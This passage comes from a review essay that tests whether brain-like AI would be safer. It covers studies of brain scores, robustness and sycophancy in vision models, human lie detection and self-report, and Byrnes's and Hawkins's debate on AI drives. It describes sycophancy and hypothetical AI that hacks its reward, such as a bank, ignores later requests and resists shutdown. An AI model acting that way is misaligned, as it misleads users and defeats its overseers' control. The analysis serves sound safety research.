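The relationship between brain similarity and robustness is much weaker across networks that were not trained on brain data for this purpose. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks of brain similarity, human-like behaviour and performance, then tested each model against adversarial attacks of three strengths. A model's average brain score explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.36). Its average behavioural score explained 7.1 per cent under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with robustness under the stronger ones.

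Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. These included how well a model matches early visual areas' responses to textures, and whether it classifies objects by shape when shape and texture conflict. Both may be worth studying further, but Hoak and colleagues calculated 318 correlations, so chance probably inflated the strongest ones.

Their study also casts doubt on an older result. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues reported that networks became more robust when their first stage simulated primary visual cortex. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude all seven such networks because their set of attacks would not run on them. Many attacks use the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the network's error, and these networks appear to alter or hide it. Such an attack can fail even when other methods would easily fool the network. The earlier tests may therefore have overstated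 the networks' robustness.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust networks, as brain-like ones may be, also see things as people do. They used four highly robust image classifiers and generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of the classifiers choose different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Then 60 people chose between the same two categories, with ten judgements for each image.

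Each classifier was tested on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier, and it agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The average across classifiers had to be 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each human choice, but a classifier with human-like categories could have done much better than the others. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86 per cent of the time, far more often than any classifier did.

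Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer estimate. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The more robust of these 17 were no closer to human judgement. Adversarial training makes a classifier's answer stable for images close to ordinary photographs, but it doesn't determine where the boundary between two categories should lie for images further from them.

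Robustness matters for safety because attackers can exploit a fragile system, but it doesn't determine a system's goals. If a system aimed to sabotage people, robustness would make it harder to trick, including for victims trying to get it to help them.

### Brain scores and agreement with false claims

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is closer to value alignment than grammar or robustness are, since an honest assistant should not abandon a correct answer under pressure. In *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to see whether models with higher brain scores were less sycophantic.

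They calculated brain scores from each model's vision encoder, the part that processes images, using fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs. To measure sycophancy, they showed each model 6,400 combinations of a photograph and a false claim, for example that a picture of a dog contains no dog. The model had to agree or disagree. If it disagreed, a second message increased the pressure to agree. Individual models ended up accepting between 3.7 and 99.5 per cent of the claims.

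Overall brain scores had a correlation of −0.255 with sycophancy, which was not significant (p = 0.424). The researchers then looked at six groups of visual regions separately. Early visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, gave the strongest correlation, −0.441. Half of the models show how loose the relationship is:

| Model | Overall brain score | Early visual score | False claims accepted |
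| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.416 | 0.362 | 73.1% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.393 | 0.350 | 3.7% |
| LFM-2-VL-8B | 0.403 | 0.332 | 96.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.382 | 0.329 | 98.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.398 | 0.316 | 42.2% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.369 | 0.273 | 99.5% |

Shah and colleagues call the link with early visual cortex reliable, mainly because one method of estimating uncertainty gave a 95 per cent interval for the correlation of −0.740 to −0.031, which excludes zero. With only 12 models, the result depends heavily on the method. The standard formula gives an interval from about −0.81 to 0.18, and an ordinary two-sided test gives p of about 0.15. Their own permutation test, which was one-sided and could detect only a negative correlation, gave p of 0.071.

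They also removed each model in turn and found that the correlation stayed negative all 12 times. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 0.001, which would be right if the 12 results were independent, but any two of them share ten models. The check is also easy to pass, since even the weak correlation for regions that respond to places (−0.178) passed it. When the researchers removed PaliGemma2-10B, which has the lowest early visual score and accepted the most claims, the correlation for early visual cortex weakened to −0.325.

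Shah and colleagues next paired the six groups of regions with five kinds of false claim, which makes 30 correlations. One of these, between early visual cortex and claims that a visible object is absent, had a p-value below 0.05 (r = −0.597, p = 0.040). If there were no real relationships, 30 tests would produce 1.5 such results on average. A standard correction for 30 tests requires a p-value below 0.0017. The paper gives the threshold as 0.0083, which is correct for six tests, and the result meets neither threshold.

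Their explanation is that an encoder that captures edges and positions accurately gives the model a "visual anchor" against false claims. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the details well. Before calculating the scores, they averaged each encoder's activity over the whole image, which discards much of the information about where things are. Later visual regions also represent the presence of a dog in a picture more directly than early ones do.

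The two LFM models are also a problem for the explanation. Shah and colleagues report that this family has the highest brain scores after normalisation, yet both models accepted 96.5 per cent of the false claims. They infer that a good vision encoder is necessary but not sufficient, and that the part of the model that writes the answer must also learn to rely on it. They may well be right about the answering part. But the normalised averages for the encoder families only range from 0.991 to 0.997, and the LFM models' ordinary scores are in the middle of the group. Qwen2-VL-2B is a clearer counterexample, since it has the highest score both overall and in early visual cortex and still accepted 73.1 per cent. The evidence that a good encoder is necessary is also weak, because Gemma-3-1B has a lower early visual score than either LFM model but rejected most of the claims.

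The sycophancy rates may not measure sycophancy alone. Every claim was false, so a model could get a very high or very low rate just by always agreeing or always disagreeing. The two LFM models had identical rates at every stage, which could mean that they were reacting more to the format of the question than to the picture. Adding true claims to the test would show whether a model can distinguish them from false ones. The paper's list of models also contains errors or unclear labels, since the LFM model described as having 8 billion weights has the identifier of a version with 450 million.

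Shah and colleagues recommend training vision encoders to match early visual cortex more closely, then measuring sycophancy again. That would be a much better test than adding more models to the correlation, especially with a control model trained on shuffled scans.

### The studies compared

| Study | What differed | What the researchers measured | What the result can show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
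| Merlin and Toneva | Training lowered or raised language models' brain scores | More than 200 tests of linguistic competence | Information shared with language regions supports linguistic competence; nothing about values |
| Karpov and colleagues | Training on scans of people making moral judgements, which failed to raise brain scores | Brain scores and ETHICS accuracy | This training did not work with these data; nothing about the effect of higher scores |
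| Aw and colleagues | Instruction-tuning | Brain scores and match with human reading times | Useful training can raise brain scores; not that higher scores improve behaviour |
| Sourati and colleagues | Prompts or training that specialised a model in one subject | Brain scores by region | Regional scores can change while the overall score hardly does |
| Dapello and colleagues (2022) | Training on macaque recordings | Robustness and match with human behaviour | Brain data can make a vision network harder to fool |
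| Shao and colleagues | Training on different human visual regions, or on chosen levels of image detail | Robustness | The gain depends on real brain responses; reliance on certain levels of detail does not explain most of it |
| Hoak and colleagues | Nothing; they compared 118 existing vision models | Robustness | Average brain scores predict robustness only weakly |
| Reznik and colleagues | Nothing; they compared 21 robust classifiers | Agreement with human categories | A robust network need not categorise as people do |
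| Shah and colleagues | Nothing; they compared 12 vision-language models | Acceptance of false claims | A possible link with early visual cortex that needs an experiment |

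## Human beings as a test of the inference

None of the models in those experiments came close to matching a whole brain, but people match one in architecture, learning rules, internal activity and behaviour. People are still hard to understand and not always kind, so resembling a brain does not guarantee that a system is understandable or wants what is good for others.

Comparing people with one another can show how much values and ease of understanding still vary when brain-likeness is as high as it can be. It can't show how much brain-likeness helps, because all people have it.

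### Predicting people and catching their lies

People predict each other well every day without any neuroscience. A driver expects other drivers to stop at a red light, and a mother can often tell from one word on the phone that her son has had a bad day. Zador and Minai hope to preserve this familiarity in brain-like AI. It is valuable, but it mostly fails when people need it most, which is when someone has a reason to hide something.

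*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged whether strangers were lying. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

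These rates would be nearly useless for catching a system that rarely lies. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 statements, of which 10 are lies, and people judge them at these rates. They would flag about 5 of the lies, but also about 386 of the truths. If they flagged fewer statements because they knew lies were rare, they would miss more of the lies.

Seeing a speaker hardly helps people detect lies. People who watched a video without sound did no better than guessing, while people who read a transcript did about as well as people who saw and heard the speaker. Bond and DePaulo think that people compare speakers with a stereotype of the tormented liar, who fidgets and looks away. But many liars feel no torment, and an honest person who fears being disbelieved may fit the stereotype. Experience doesn't seem to help, since police officers, judges and psychologists are no more accurate than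 students.

Later studies mostly agree, although *The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* mentions some recent exceptions. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), 123 judges averaged 45 per cent accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the judges' accuracy scored 0.15, so someone who did well on some statements was not much more likely to do well on the rest. Consistency was 0.94 for how easily the speakers gave themselves away. Some people are easy to read and others fool almost everyone, though all have human brains. An AI system with a thoroughly human manner could be either kind.

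A program can detect lies better than people by learning from labelled examples. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, unaided judges were right 46 per cent of the time, and an algorithm trained on written statements was right 67 per cent of the time. So the statements contained clues that the judges didn't use. Knowing about such clues may not be enough to detect lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal signs of lying gave true statements slightly higher credibility ratings, but were no better at judging lies.

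Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judge and the speaker had already met, so their results don't test the familiarity that comes from knowing someone. A friend can compare a story with years of behaviour, which makes lying harder. But the liar also knows what the friend will believe and can watch for signs of doubt. *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?* describes an experiment in which liars gradually became better at managing their stories and manner with friends than with strangers. It concludes that familiarity probably helps the liar more than the person being lied to.

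Laboratory experiments may also understate how well people detect lies. Most of the lies in these experiments have no serious consequences, and the judges can't check what they are told. Outside the laboratory, people often discover a lie later, from a bank statement or a witness. That is a good way to catch liars, but it depends on outside evidence and would work equally well on a machine unlike any brain.

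### The reasons people give for their own choices

Outsiders can't read a person, and even the person can be wrong about why they made a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had mattered.

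In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, they used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The participants missed most of the swaps. Many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes citing features that only this face had.

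Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it. An observer could do the same, and in several of their comparisons, people who had only heard a description of the situation named much the same causes as the participants. When a participant's explanation is correct, it may be because they have a correct theory of what causes such behaviour.

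The researchers chose situations in which the real cause was hard to notice and the choices hardly mattered, so these experiments don't show that people know nothing about themselves. Someone who adds up a bill on paper, for example, can report the steps accurately. But a human-like system that explains itself could give explanations that are fluent, sincere and wrong, as people did in these experiments. Keswani and colleagues were right to ask for faithful reports as well as human-like reasoning, because people often don't report their own reasoning faithfully.

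Neither kind of evidence comes close to revealing the mechanism behind a person's behavior. A wife may know exactly how her husband will react to a joke, but neither of them can say how his neurons produce the reaction. Minai accepts that brain-like AI would have the same limitation, and writes that a universally aligned, explainable and trustworthy agent is no more realistic than a human with those qualities.

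### Similar brains, different values

People who could all pass the same test of understanding right and wrong still differ greatly in their values. The clearest case is psychopathy, a set of traits that includes a lack of remorse, shallow emotions, manipulation and impulsiveness. Clinicians usually measure it with a 20-item checklist scored from 0 to 40, so it is a matter of degree. People with high scores can often explain why cheating a pensioner is wrong, but they are less likely than other people to care.

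Important as this difference is, it is not obvious in brain scans. For decades many researchers suspected that it lay in the amygdala, a small region involved in fear and other emotions. Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs reviewed the scanning studies in *How Reliable Are Amygdala Findings in Psychopathy?* (2022) and found that only a minority had reported a significant difference there. An earlier meta-analysis by Deming and Koenigs, *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (2020), did find some patterns across studies, including more activity in regions along the midline of the cortex and less in part of the anterior cingulate, a region that helps direct attention to important events. These patterns are averages over groups and don't explain the mechanism behind psychopathy.

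Reviews may even have made the evidence for structural brain abnormalities in psychopathy look more consistent than it is. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, compared studies of brain structure with the reviews that summarised them. Null results made up a much smaller share of the findings in the reviews than in the original studies.

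Whatever makes one person callous and another kind must have some physical basis in the brain. Studies may have failed to find a reliable marker because their samples are often small and scanners are bad at measuring the small, deep cell groups that may matter most. But if scans can't reliably separate a callous human brain from a kind one, a high brain score based on similar scans can't show which of the two a model resembles.

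### Good people with new powers

A defender could reply that engineers would copy a kind person. Mineault and colleagues think that even copying Gandhi would raise difficult questions about identity and values. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, raises a different problem in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), which is that a good person's values might not survive a great change in circumstances.

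Trained networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs and under adversarial attack, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack these weaknesses. People formed their values while living with limited power among others who could resist them. If AI gave them enormous power very quickly, their moral development might not keep up, and their values might lead to more or less random judgments in the new situations.

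This could happen even if the AI were trying to help. A system that searched for whatever its user liked most might find an adversarial attack on human judgment, such as something like an addictive game but much stronger, or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

The argument applies at least as strongly to a digital copy of a person. A copy could run much faster than the original, make thousands of duplicates of itself and edit its own memory, and no one has any experience of following their conscience with such abilities.

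Dai's argument is an analogy, and no one can test it directly. Human values have adapted to some very large changes. People who grew up in villages learned to live in cities of millions, and moral arguments helped to end legal slavery. But those changes took generations, during which people could object to each other's mistakes. Minai similarly worries that if artificial agents keep learning over a long life, their "factory settings" for good behaviour could wear away, or the agents could deliberately remove them.

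### A learner and its drives

Steven Byrnes, whose hope of copying human social drives came up at the start, has a theory of why a very brain-like system might have quite inhuman motives. He set it out in a series of essays in 2022, revised it in January 2026, and summarises the changes in Byrnes (2026), *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. He thinks it learns from scratch, so its outputs at birth are as useless as those of an untrained network. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and evolution has fixed most of what it does. It produces innate reactions and sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, such as negative signals for pain and positive ones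 for eating when hungry.

The same kind of learner can then acquire very different aims. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward the approval of others. Byrnes argues that even a desire for justice comes, directly or indirectly, from such rewards. His example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by trial and error. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to care about justice.

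Some evidence supports the division. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay on the theory, cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That would make sense if evolution had built many special-purpose circuits there and a more uniform learner elsewhere. Other experiments have found cell groups in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated mice seek company. But many evolutionary psychologists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, as do some cognitive scientists who think it starts with built-in concepts. The essay calls the details of the theory far from validated.

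If Byrnes is right, what matters for safety is which drives the developers of a brain-like system include. He sorts the options roughly as follows:

| Kind of drive | Example | Would developers include it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed for general intelligence | Curiosity, perhaps attention to human speech | Yes, because the system would not work without it |
| Human, but not needed for intelligence | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness | Only if they learned how it works and chose to add it |
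| Not found in any animal | Increasing a bank balance | Probably, because it is easy to write and useful at first |

Byrnes uses psychopathy in his argument for putting sympathy in the second row. Some people with little sympathy or guilt can do science, run companies and carry out elaborate plans, so those feelings can't be necessary for general intelligence. The imaging reviews don't confirm his theory's suggestion that the difference lies in the hypothalamus or brainstem, but this step depends only on behaviour, and one capable person without much sympathy would be enough to establish it.

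A developer in a hurry would copy the brain's learning system, add curiosity, and write a simple reward for the system's intended goal. The result would have human-like ability, and perhaps many human-like concepts, without human-like motives. A system rewarded for a bank balance might do honest work while it was weak, then discover that hacking the bank increases the balance more. Its learning rule and much of its internal activity could still closely resemble a person's.

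Byrnes also doubts that legibility would solve the problem. People might eventually understand any single entry in such a system's model of the world, but there would be millions of entries, and the system would keep changing them as it learned. A company that paused its system for every inspection could lose to one that didn't. Some people have told him that a brain-like system would be easier to understand than a language model. He calls this "a red herring", because the same problems would remain even if it were true.

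The theory is about future systems that learn continually from an explicit reward. It applies much less to current language models, which get most of their abilities by imitating text. The Asterisk essay accepts that if language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, the theory may have little to offer AI safety.

### Hawkins and the harmless map

Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company to study the neocortex, starts from nearly the same division and reaches the opposite conclusion. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he compares the neocortex, the large folded sheet that covers the human brain, to a map. A map can help someone do good or harm, but it has no goals of its own. Greed and the urge to survive come from older parts of the brain, which he does not plan to copy.

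Hawkins adds that designers would have to make a special effort to give a machine dangerous motives, and that they can build in safeguards, as carmakers do with automatic brakes. To pursue a harmful goal against its makers' wishes, a machine would have to accept their first request and ignore all later ones. It would also need enough control over the world's resources to stop anyone from switching it off. He considers both conditions unlikely.

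Byrnes agrees that a cortex alone would have no goals, but says nobody plans to build a cortex alone. Hawkins wants robots that could construct a base on Mars, and says they would need goals so that they don't lie around in the sun all day. Some part of the machine must therefore judge which plans are good. The machine's safety depends on that part, and Hawkins says little about how to design it.

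The rule for judging plans is hard to write because the judging part has to be fairly simple. If it understood the world well enough to recognise a good Mars base, it would itself be an intelligent system that needed motives. A simple rule will only approximate what the designers want, and a clever learner may find plans that satisfy the rule but not the designers. A machine motivated to finish its first task also has a reason to ignore later requests that would interrupt it, without anyone programming that reason separately.

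Hawkins has the stronger argument about a system that only answers questions about its map, which would probably be much safer than one that acts. But his own theory makes it hard to stop at such a system. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first working system based on the theory. Monty learns about objects by moving its sensors over them, and movement plays a part at every stage of its processing. Monty is not dangerous, but a system that learns by acting needs some way to choose its actions, and a more capable successor would need a better one.

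Before this exchange, Bostrom had raised concerns about partial copies of brains in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes whole brain emulation, a faithful digital copy of a particular brain, from neuromorphic AI, which combines some of the brain's principles with artificial ones. He suggests that neuromorphic AI may be an especially unsafe kind of AI, and that research aimed at emulation might produce it first. A partial copy might keep the intelligence but lose the motives that a faithful copy could inherit, and its builders might not fully understand the mechanisms they used.

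So safety need not increase steadily as a system becomes more like a brain. If an engineer copied a brain piece by piece and started with the parts that made the system more capable, the most dangerous stage could come shortly before the copy was complete.

### The case for copying the right parts

The best defence of brain-like AI is compatible with all of this. People are the only generally intelligent agents with a long record of living together, and that record is better than the news suggests. Millions of strangers share crowded trains every day, and hardly any of them attack or rob each other. Fear of punishment explains part of this, but most people also dislike hurting others. Something in their brains and upbringing produces that dislike, so it is at least possible to build a capable agent that has it. Nobody has comparable evidence for motives that engineers have newly invented.

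Differences between people can also support the defence. If people with equal intelligence differ in sympathy, sympathy may depend on mechanisms that researchers could find and strengthen. Engineers could then try to build a system with more sympathy than most people have and no jealousy.

Mineault and colleagues take this selective approach. They admit that humans fight wars, favour their own group and are open to manipulation, and that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce these faults. They would copy the robustness of human perception and the ability to cooperate, including the ability to work out what others think.

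To do this, they would first have to find out which mechanisms produce cooperation, and they concede that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for safety. They would also have to show that the good properties can be separated from the bad ones, since loyalty to friends and hostility to outsiders, for example, might share a mechanism. Working out what others think doesn't make anyone kind, so they also need the brain's reward functions, which they hope to infer from behaviour, trained networks and comparisons between species. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so they would need recordings or interventions to choose among those functions.

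In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Byrnes distinguishes AI that its makers control from AI with social instincts of its own. For the second kind, researchers would have to identify the circuits in the steering subsystem that produce social rewards, and what triggers them. This is harder than finding a "sympathy centre", because seeing a sad person can make someone sad, but can also make them pleased if the person is a rival. Some circuit has to determine which reaction occurs, and no one knows how it works.

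Researchers would also have to explain how innate circuits respond to ideas that evolution never met. A scientist can feel ashamed of a mistake in front of an admired colleague, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "thought assessors", circuits that learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions from activity in the learner. A standard learning rule shows how one might work:

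p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

change in wᵢ = η (s − p) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is 1 if a learned pattern is active and 0 if not, p is the predicted reaction, s is the actual reaction, and η sets the speed of learning. For example, a teacher shouts at a pupil in a blue classroom, and the shouting triggers an innate distress reaction, so s is 1. One pattern represents the teacher's disappointment and another the blue walls. Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5, so both rise to 0.5. The next day the pupil sits in the blue room and nothing happens, so the weight for the walls falls to 0.25. When the teacher is disappointed and shouts again, this time in the corridor, the weight for disappointment rises to 0.75. Eventually the thought of disappointing the teacher is enough on its own to predict distress, and the steering subsystem can respond to that prediction even though it has no concept of a teacher.

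The process can also go wrong if the teacher shouts only at pupils who get caught. Getting caught then predicts distress better than doing wrong does, so the pupil may learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. An engineer who copied the circuit perfectly would still have to arrange the right experiences for the system.

According to the Asterisk essay, songbirds may have something like a thought assessor. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came closer to the memory than expected. When it sings to a potential mate, the brain suppresses these signals. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation, as the theory requires. But the theory also predicts hundreds or thousands of assessors in a human brain, mostly in the striatum and nearby regions, and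 nobody has shown that they exist. Finding out would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, according to the essay.

Byrnes thinks a kind upbringing could not make up for the wrong drives. A system that keeps learning will eventually leave the environment its makers designed, as children leave home, and will then settle into whatever behaviour its innate rewards favour in the real world. The essay acknowledges that even the right human drives might not be enough for a superintelligence. Those drives evolved among people of roughly equal strength, who could punish a cheat or walk away from a bully, and a superintelligence might never meet anyone who could punish it or walk away from it.
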